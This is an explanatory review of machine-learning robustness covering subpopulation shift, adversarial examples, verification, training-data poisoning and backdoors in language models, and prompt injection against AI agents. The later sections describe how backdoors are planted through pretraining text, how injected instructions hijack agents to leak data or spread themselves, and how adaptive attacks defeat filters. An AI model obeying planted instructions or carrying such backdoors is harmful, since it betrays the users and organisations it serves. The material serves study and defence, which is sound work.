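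Other methods look for clusters in a model's internal features and treat each cluster as a group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applied this idea to TabPFN, a model that classifies a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. In a simulation where two large groups supplied 90% of the labelled rows, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was only 31% in the worst group. For a typical row from a small group, 23% of the weight in the comparison fell on rows from the same group. Group DRO with inferred groups raised that share to 56%, and worst-group accuracy also rose, with changes to only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model.

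Many methods that train without group labels still need them afterwards to choose between versions of the model. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that infers groups during training, then uses a labelled validation set to refit the last layer and pick the final model. The method's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best rival with the same access to labels. The rivals' figures come from their own papers, whose test procedures differed.

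A more controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that much of the improvement came from the labelled data. Two ways of inferring groups gave worst-group accuracies of 69% and 79% before the last layer was refitted, and both gave about 90% afterwards. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from labelling the groups in a modest validation set than from looking for a better way to infer them.

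### When the groups themselves change

Group DRO prepares a model for subpopulation shift, so it assumes that the mix of groups changes but the data within each group stay the same. Two studies from 2025 tested what happens when that assumption fails.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided people into six groups by race (White, Black or other) and by whether they earned more than that amount. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural mix. Worst-group accuracy was 0.08 with ordinary training, 0.56 with group DRO, and 0.61 with a new method that also accounts for limited changes within each group.

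The jump from 0.08 is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary model scored little better than one that predicts a low income for everyone. Such a model would score 0 in three of these groups and 1 in the other three, for an average of 0.5, while being right about 76% of the people in the dataset. The ordinary model averaged 0.55 across groups, with a gap of 0.92 between the best and worst. Lowering the threshold for predicting a high income might have corrected much of this, but Konti and colleagues didn't test that, or resampling. The difference between 0.56 and 0.61 is also smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.06 in the second figure. The new method had a clearer advantage when they varied the education mix more widely, staying at 0.60 or above while group DRO fell to between 0.40 and 0.45.

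Jo and colleagues changed the rare group directly. In the portraits, the blond men in the training data wore no glasses and those in the test data did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl, such as ducks, in training and seabirds in testing. Worst-group accuracies were:

| | Portraits, original | Portraits, changed | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
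| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

On the portraits, the two established methods each lost about 30 points, while Jo and colleagues' method lost 18. Their method trains the model to withstand small shifts in its internal features, with larger shifts for smaller groups because a few examples represent a group poorly.

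The original Waterbirds dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, group DRO scores 94.1% on the original test and only 2.4 points lower after the change. Without the correction, it appears to improve. The large drop on the portraits therefore shows what can happen to a rare group, but it isn't typical. Even there, 59.8% is better than the 47.7% that ordinary training achieved on the original portraits.

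### Equal group sizes are not always best

Developers often try to collect the same amount of data from every group. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tested whether that is necessary. They averaged accuracy across groups, counting each group equally. In a simplified mathematical model, equal group sizes gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes they tried, including some very unequal ones, reached 91.8% or more.

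Suppose a version of Waterbirds contained 40% waterbirds on water, 10% waterbirds on land, 40% landbirds on water and 10% landbirds on land. Some groups would be four times as large as others, but a model couldn't learn to use the background as a shortcut because it wouldn't help predict the kind of bird. Where the background is a shortcut and waterbirds on land are hard to photograph, a developer could remove the shortcut by adding landbirds on water instead.

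Pan and colleagues then trained real networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, and again many unequal mixes did about as well as the equal one. Some did better, though with so many mixes a few would do so by luck. The researchers also used their mathematical model to calculate which groups to enlarge or shrink for the fastest improvement. With the total number of examples fixed, changing the group sizes this way raised accuracy faster than moving towards equal sizes. However, they chose starting mixes for which the model predicted a large advantage, so the benefit would probably be smaller for other mixes.

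The calculated mix also served as a target for resampling. On one version of Waterbirds, oversampling the groups to equal sizes gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, and oversampling to the calculated mix gave 54.1%. The reported figures for undersampling to equal sizes can't be right, because the average accuracy across groups (77.7%) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (83.7%).

### The sceptical evidence from medical imaging

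Methods that do well on Waterbirds have a much weaker record on medical images. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including resampling and group DRO. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets of images such as chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans, and grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type. No method significantly improved on ordinary training in worst-group performance, the gap between groups or overall performance, whether the test data came from the original source or a new one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, note that a separate benchmark on chest X-rays gave similar results.

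Some of the methods may still help. Zong and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and compared their average ranks, so a set of 110 brain scans could count for as much as a set of 370,955 X-rays. Half the datasets had fewer than 1,000 images, and in sets that small, chance can easily hide a real improvement.

Small datasets can't be the whole explanation. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used seven datasets with at least 10,000 images each, and many of the methods still did not reliably beat ordinary training. They suspect that earlier studies compared new methods with badly tuned baselines. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and its learning rate affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups. Combining several random alterations of the training images consistently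 narrowed the gaps without lowering accuracy, which fits Jeon and colleagues' preference for simple augmentation.

Another explanation, from Zong and colleagues, is that each method corrects one kind of problem, such as unequal group sizes or a misleading correlation, while medical data often have several at once, including wrong labels and differences in how hard a disease is to see. Waterbirds was deliberately designed with one main problem.

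The methods may also receive the wrong groups. Training for the worst-served sex won't stop a network from using chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung if both men and women have drains. Grouping patients by disease and whether they have a drain would make more sense, as Waterbirds groups images by bird and background. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) examined whether the choice of groups matters by varying the groups supplied to four methods, in 306 models on four datasets.

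Zong and colleagues found that choosing between ordinary models by their performance in the worst-served group, instead of overall, significantly improved results for that group without significantly reducing overall performance. This requires group labels for the validation data but no new training method. It does nothing to prevent a model that is fair at one hospital from being unfair at others.

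### More weight or more data?

Group DRO trains a model to minimize only the largest group loss. Making results worse for the better-served groups doesn't in itself reduce that loss, but the method also does little to protect those groups. On the Waterbirds dataset, it raised accuracy in the worst group by 27.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. If waterbirds on land became common, group DRO could improve average accuracy too.

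More data can sometimes avoid the trade-off. With group DRO and a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images. In the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. Weighting the smallest group more heavily doesn't add variety, because it only repeats the same 56 images. Sagawa and colleagues assume as a rule of thumb that this kind of gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so halving it would take about 224 images, four times as many. For the blond men, adding photographs of some who wear glasses would address the problem directly.

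If a model performs badly on a group even in its training data, more examples of the same kind are less likely to be enough. The cause may be wrong labels, poor images or too little weight given to the group in training. Xu and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on how much a group's share of the data matters. In one study of chest X-rays, performance differed significantly between women and men, possibly because one sex's images were harder to read. In a study of brain scans, performance was not significantly worse for the under-represented group than for the over-represented one.

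### Language models

Researchers designed most of these methods for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. The sentence-pair result above came from BERT, an early language model used as a classifier. Applying the methods to a chatbot is harder because users are rarely labeled by group and many questions have no single right answer.

Several recent projects have adapted group DRO to large language models, but the groups are often not groups of people. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the groups are levels of problem difficulty. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026), they are sources of training data, and the source on which the model does worst changes during training. Better results on hard problems or neglected datasets may not help patients who describe their symptoms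 in their own words.

*RobustDebias* (2026) uses distributionally robust training to reduce bias in language models, treating text about gender and text about religion as separate subpopulations. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that trains a model on people's preferences between answers and minimises the loss for the group whose preferences the model fits worst.

Making models larger does not seem to be a substitute for such training. Tan and colleagues found that large models that handle both images and text were more accurate on average but still had gaps between groups, and that these gaps were at best slightly smaller in larger versions.

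## How is resistance to manipulated inputs and training data tested?

Testers assess how well a system resists manipulation by attacking it within limits they write down beforehand. An attack can alter the inputs to a trained model, for example by placing a sticker on a road sign, or it can alter the model's training data. Attacks on secrecy, such as copying a model, concern security rather than robustness.

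### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a company claims that its skin lesion classifier is right 85% of the time under attack. The attacker might want any wrong answer, only errors that label malignant moles as harmless, or only errors for one group of patients. The attacker might have a copy of the model (a white-box attack) or see only its answers (a black-box attack). The attacker might alter every pixel slightly or a few pixels completely, and might get ten tries or a million. The classifier could score 85% against one of these attackers and 0% against another, so a hospital can't interpret the figure without knowing the threat model.

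*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) specifies all four parts. The attacker wants a language model to run a harmful command whenever a certain trigger appears, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker knows nothing about the model's design or how its developers train it. They can add documents to the training text but change nothing else, and those documents can make up at most 0.1% of the text.

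An attack that succeeds even when the attacker knows very little is a serious warning. A test of a defence, however, should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires the threat model to include this assumption, since a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone works out what it does.

### Adversarial examples

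An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For a real input x with correct label y, testers look for the worst input within a permitted distance ε:

maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the change to the input, θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss, and the bars denote the size of the change. Researchers mostly measure this size by either the largest change to any one pixel value or the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If the model still answers correctly after the worst permitted change, it will also answer correctly after any other permitted change.

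Tiny changes to a model's inputs can add up. Suppose a linear model's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises the inputs with positive weights by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.1, which moves the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the attacker instead chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. Good results with random noise, as in ImageNet-C, are therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

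The result also depends on the limit ε. If a photograph's score is 0.8 above the threshold, changing each input by 0.1 can flip the answer. With a limit of 0.05 per input, the score can move by at most 0.5, which is too little to flip it.

One explanation of adversarial examples is that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over short distances. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trace this idea to a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues and list several other explanations. One is that models rely on features that predict the label even on new data, but that a small change to the input can destroy.

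The choice of ε is partly arbitrary. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* that people often believe a small change shouldn't alter the label but don't know precisely what "small" means.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst inputs that the developer can find. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with stating it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

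minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of images, the training program changes the pixels in several small steps that raise the loss, keeping the total change within ε. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Group DRO also minimizes a maximum loss, but it takes the maximum over groups of examples rather than over changes to each example. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

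RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026. The last column gives the category's average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, counting only models for which Bunzel found an undefended network of exactly the same design.

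| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 categories) | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

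Pixel brightness values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. On CIFAR-10, the best model still fails on about a quarter of the images when changes that small are allowed. This is an improvement on October 2020, when one of the best models failed on about 34%, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

The last column is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost by defending a model than a comparison with the best undefended model of any design, which gives average gaps of 7.7 to 29.5 points. However, the column relies on baselines that Bunzel took from other people's published figures. For example, one defended ImageNet model beat its undefended counterpart by 0.4 points, but that baseline came from an older training recipe.

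Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that it must, using a task roughly like this one. A model has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time and which small changes can't affect, and 1,000 weak clues, each of which leans towards the right answer by 0.1 amid random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak clues gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each weak clue by 0.2 can reverse its lean, and the sum is then right only 0.1% of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so it is more robust but nearly five percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs.

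Real tasks may not have this structure. Ashtiani and colleagues cite evidence that in real image collections, pictures from different categories are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They add that learning such a classifier from a reasonable amount of data may still be impossible. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy.

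Evidence from trained models can't settle whether robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied how much weight training gives to robustness in two networks, and found that raising it increased accuracy under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy. This demonstrates a trade-off for one method, but doesn't show that every possible method has one. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of defended models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, so at least part of the early loss was avoidable, though developers choosing a model today still have to accept the loss that remains.

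### Why published defences failed

Many defences proved weaker than they first looked when they were attacked more carefully. *Auto-ART* reports that AutoAttack's creators used their tool to retest more than 50 defended models, and that accuracy under attack was often more than 10 points lower than the original papers had claimed.

One common reason that tests overstate a defence's strength is that the usual attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a defence rounds the model's score to the nearest whole number, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the score the same, so the attack has no direction to follow and fails. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by using the unrounded score.

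An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack on it. If the developers change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack on the changed version, much as they need fresh test data after using a test set to choose a model.

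Trying an adaptive attack, one designed to break a particular defence, isn't enough to show that the defence is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Incentives probably also weaken testing, because people who have spent months on a defence have little reason to spend as long trying to break it.

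RobustBench's maintainers accept that adaptive attacks can't be standardised, but they argue that a fixed set of attacks gives accurate results for most models if the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model may enter. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks and aim to show the best available estimate of each model's robustness. A fixed set works reasonably well for plain networks with adversarial training, which don't hide their gradients, but a developer with a new kind of defence can't rely on it. Nor can developers rely on it to test defences that protect language models from jailbreaks and from prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypass these defences too.

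Some simple checks can expose a faulty test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends increasing how much the attacker may change the input until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If a classifier still recognises cats when the attacker may turn the whole picture grey, the attack isn't working properly. An attack that takes many steps should also do better than one that takes a single step.

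Testers should combine the results of different attacks by counting an image as a failure if any attack fools the model on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on a different 30 of 100 images. Reported separately, the model's accuracy is 70% under each attack, but an attacker who can use both fools it on 60 images, which reduces its accuracy to 40%. The combined figure is still only an upper limit on the model's robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

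### Proof instead of attack

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no permitted change to an input can alter a model's answer. This is easy for a linear model, because if each input value can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a network with many layers, a verifier starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer, through to the final scores. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the proof is complete.

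The ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose two units pass on the same pixel's value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width can build up over many layers and prevent a proof even when no adversarial example exists. Verifiers therefore split the problem into cases and calculate tighter ranges for each, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

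*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest between eight teams' tools for verifying neural networks. In a typical problem, a tool received a network, an image, a permitted change and a time limit, and had to produce a proof or a counterexample. It gained 10 points for a correct result, got nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong result. The heavy penalty makes sense because a false proof is worse than none. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a group of mostly American universities. Its team also helped to expose a fault in Marabou, the third-placed tool, which relied on outside software that could wrongly report that no counterexample existed.

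Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it suits larger models. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the network to classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line size below

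R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. If doubling σ to 1.0 changed the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius would fall to about 0.52. The tester has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence level, such as 99.9%.

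A radius of 0.64 allows only small changes when they are spread across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Changing each by 0.012, or about three steps of brightness, uses up the radius. An attacker who may change each number by eight steps, as in the leaderboard's main test, can reach a distance of 1.74. That is outside the radius the proof covers, so the attacker could succeed even if the proof is correct.

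Such proofs don't cover changes beyond the permitted distance, such as a rotation or the sticker on the stop sign. Resistance to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. In an experiment cited in *Auto-ART*, researchers tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

A proof of this kind also covers only the images the tester checked, and a stable answer may still be wrong. The proof does not rule out behaviour that someone planted during training and that is triggered by a larger change to the input than the proof covers.

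### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, for example by giving many images the wrong labels. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* explains that anyone who publishes online can try to plant a backdoor, because language models learn from vast amounts of public text.

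Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger that activates a backdoor, so a model with one can pass them. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and clean models averaged 58.3%. Researchers therefore study the risk by poisoning a training set themselves, training a model on it, and measuring its behavior with and without the trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to plant a backdoor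 that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor never worked reliably with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the share had mattered instead of the number, an attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to affect the largest models as much as the smallest.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether these backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

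Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters, but the number needed depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools, during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

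To test whether poisoning survives later training, Hu and colleagues trained models on poisoned text, put them through three stages of clean post-training, and counted how often a trigger made them issue the attacker's command. One trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker has to plant.

| Parameters | Prompts on which the ordinary trigger worked | Prompts on which the rare trigger worked |
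|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 tries. A success rate of 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with a rate as low as 8% on a single try. The single-try rate is the risk to a user who encounters the trigger once, though an attacker whose trigger appears in thousands of conversations may care more about the 32-try rate.

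About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text. With only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model. Those 2,500 documents contained about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. Making an assistant run a command after post-training therefore seems much harder than making a raw model produce gibberish.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this through comments on public web pages by simulating the process on stored copies of pages. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived when a program extracted the text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, which gives a chance of 0.13% per page. To get 250 documents through,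 an attacker would have to target nearly 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Commercial developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Later training on clean conversations removed more of this bias in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, larger models had stronger backdoors after post-training. This may be because training on ordinary conversations can change how a model talks about companies but does little to remove a response to a trigger that never appears in them. Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones, so it is still unknown whether greater size helps or hurts at commercial scale.

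Developers can look for poisoned examples in the training data, limit their effect during training, or examine the finished model. Anthropic argues that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects them. With adversarial examples, by contrast, the attacker can study a finished defence. But inspecting the data may not be enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend also examining the model's internal workings and auditing it after training.

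Hu and colleagues put more trust in controlling what a deployed model can do. A program that checks each command before it runs, or a person who approves the risky ones, can stop a harmful action even if no one has found the trigger.

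## How well do AI agents resist instructions planted in what they read?

The best AI agents now resist nearly all the planted instructions in their developers' own tests, but an attacker who studies a particular agent can still find ways to manipulate it. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will open while it works, without needing to corrupt its training data. NIST calls this form of prompt injection "agent hijacking".

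### Instructions and data in one stream

An ordinary program that adds up a column of prices does the same thing whatever a supplier writes beside them, because its instructions are in the code and the prices are only data. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins and ends, but only training makes the model treat the parts differently.

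Suppose a company asks an agent to read ten quotations and enter the cheapest supplier in a spreadsheet. One quotation includes an instruction for any AI system that reads it to choose that supplier regardless of price. The agent has to use the price in that quotation but ignore the instruction, although both are text in the same file. If it follows the instruction, the company will overpay, and probably nobody will notice unless someone rereads the quotations.

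The harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent with access to a mailbox might leak the company's emails, but one that can only fill in a spreadsheet can't. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in mid-2025. A single crafted email could make Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Cross also reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made an agent copy the injected instructions into its own emails and files, where other agents could read them.

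### How testers build a test

Testers give the agent a realistic task, plant an instruction in something it has to read, and define a forbidden outcome that a program can check for. In the quotation example, the program would check whether the spreadsheet names the planted supplier although a cheaper one exists. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* describes a typical set-up, in which simulated workplaces contain email, calendars, documents and a staff database. Some of this material contains a placeholder, which the attacker's text replaces when the agent opens it, so testers can try many attacks without rebuilding the workplace.

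The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden outcome. Testers should also measure how often the agent finishes the real task, because otherwise an agent that refuses to open any attachment would get a perfect score.

Agents with the same attack success rate can differ in how widely they are vulnerable. Suppose testers try ten attacks in each of 50 scenarios, and 20 of the 500 attempts succeed, a rate of 4%. If all the successes come from two scenarios, the agent has two serious weaknesses but resisted every attack in the other 48. If they come from 20 different scenarios, an attacker with ten tries can succeed in 40% of the scenarios tested. Some developers therefore also report the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts.

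### Fixed attacks, attackers who adapt, and contests

A fixed set of attacks is cheap to run and gives every model the same test, but it goes out of date as developers train their models to resist similar attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company has dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* says that the company, which tests AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. That prevents memorisation, but the attacks still can't change in response to a new defence.

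Adaptive attacks change in response to the defence they target, and are already the standard for testing defences of image classifiers. OpenAI has automated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of a contest run by Gray Swan. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13%. A low success rate for human attackers is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists.

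Public contests add variety because hundreds of people try whatever attacks they can think of. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States. An attack counted only if it succeeded without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These averages include attempts by beginners and early failures, so they probably understate what a patient expert could do.

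In an earlier Gray Swan contest, between 15% and 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, according to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on a model that anyone can download and then try them on a commercial one.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that adaptive attacks could defeat most of 12 published defences. Since then, OpenAI has begun training its models against GPT-Red, Anthropic has published results for up to 200 attack attempts per scenario, and both have had outside companies test their agents. Both now offer automatic checks on what a coding agent is about to do.

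### Ranking sources, filtering text and restricting actions

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instruction, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and text from tools and documents last. They train it on many conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the higher-ranked one while still completing the task. For example, the model must learn to use the price in a quotation without obeying an instruction written beside it.

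The ranking makes a planted instruction less likely to work, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist one in any particular document. A user may also want the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as a guide to installing a program, so the model can't ignore them all. Training on more attacks doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

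Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model or what comes out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both kinds in a setting called auto mode. One filter looks for planted instructions in incoming text and adds a warning. Another checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or depart from what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the second filter with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

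Auto mode replaces the older practice of asking users to approve each action, which appears to be a weak safeguard. Users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. People might take more care with their own projects than with an artificial one, but that probably wouldn't close such a large gap.

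When defences are layered, their failure rates can multiply. If a model follows 2% of planted instructions and a filter misses 10% of the resulting actions, only 0.2% of attacks succeed, provided the two failures are unrelated. An attacker who can test both layers will look for cases where both fail, so the real figure may be much higher.

Restricting what the agent can do offers a firmer guarantee. For the quotations, a model without tools could read each document and pass on only a number, and an ordinary program could pick the lowest and fill in the spreadsheet. A supplier's text could then affect only that number. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a general version of this design, called CaMeL. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the documents, and a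 program enforces rules about where each piece of information may go.

The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of what it reports, so a planted sentence could still make the reading model report the wrong price. The guarantee also depends on the software that enforces the limits. Cross describes two flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, that let an injection run unauthorised code because of how the framework connected the model's output to its tools. The design also makes agents less flexible, because an agent can't plan an installation before it has read the installation guide.

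A simpler restriction is to give no agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents an injection from stealing data, though the injection may still get the agent to delete files.

### What current tests show

Three sets of tests compare GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with its predecessor. The figures are attack success rates:

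| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's collection of 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach, a security company's benchmark | 33.3% | 7.6% |

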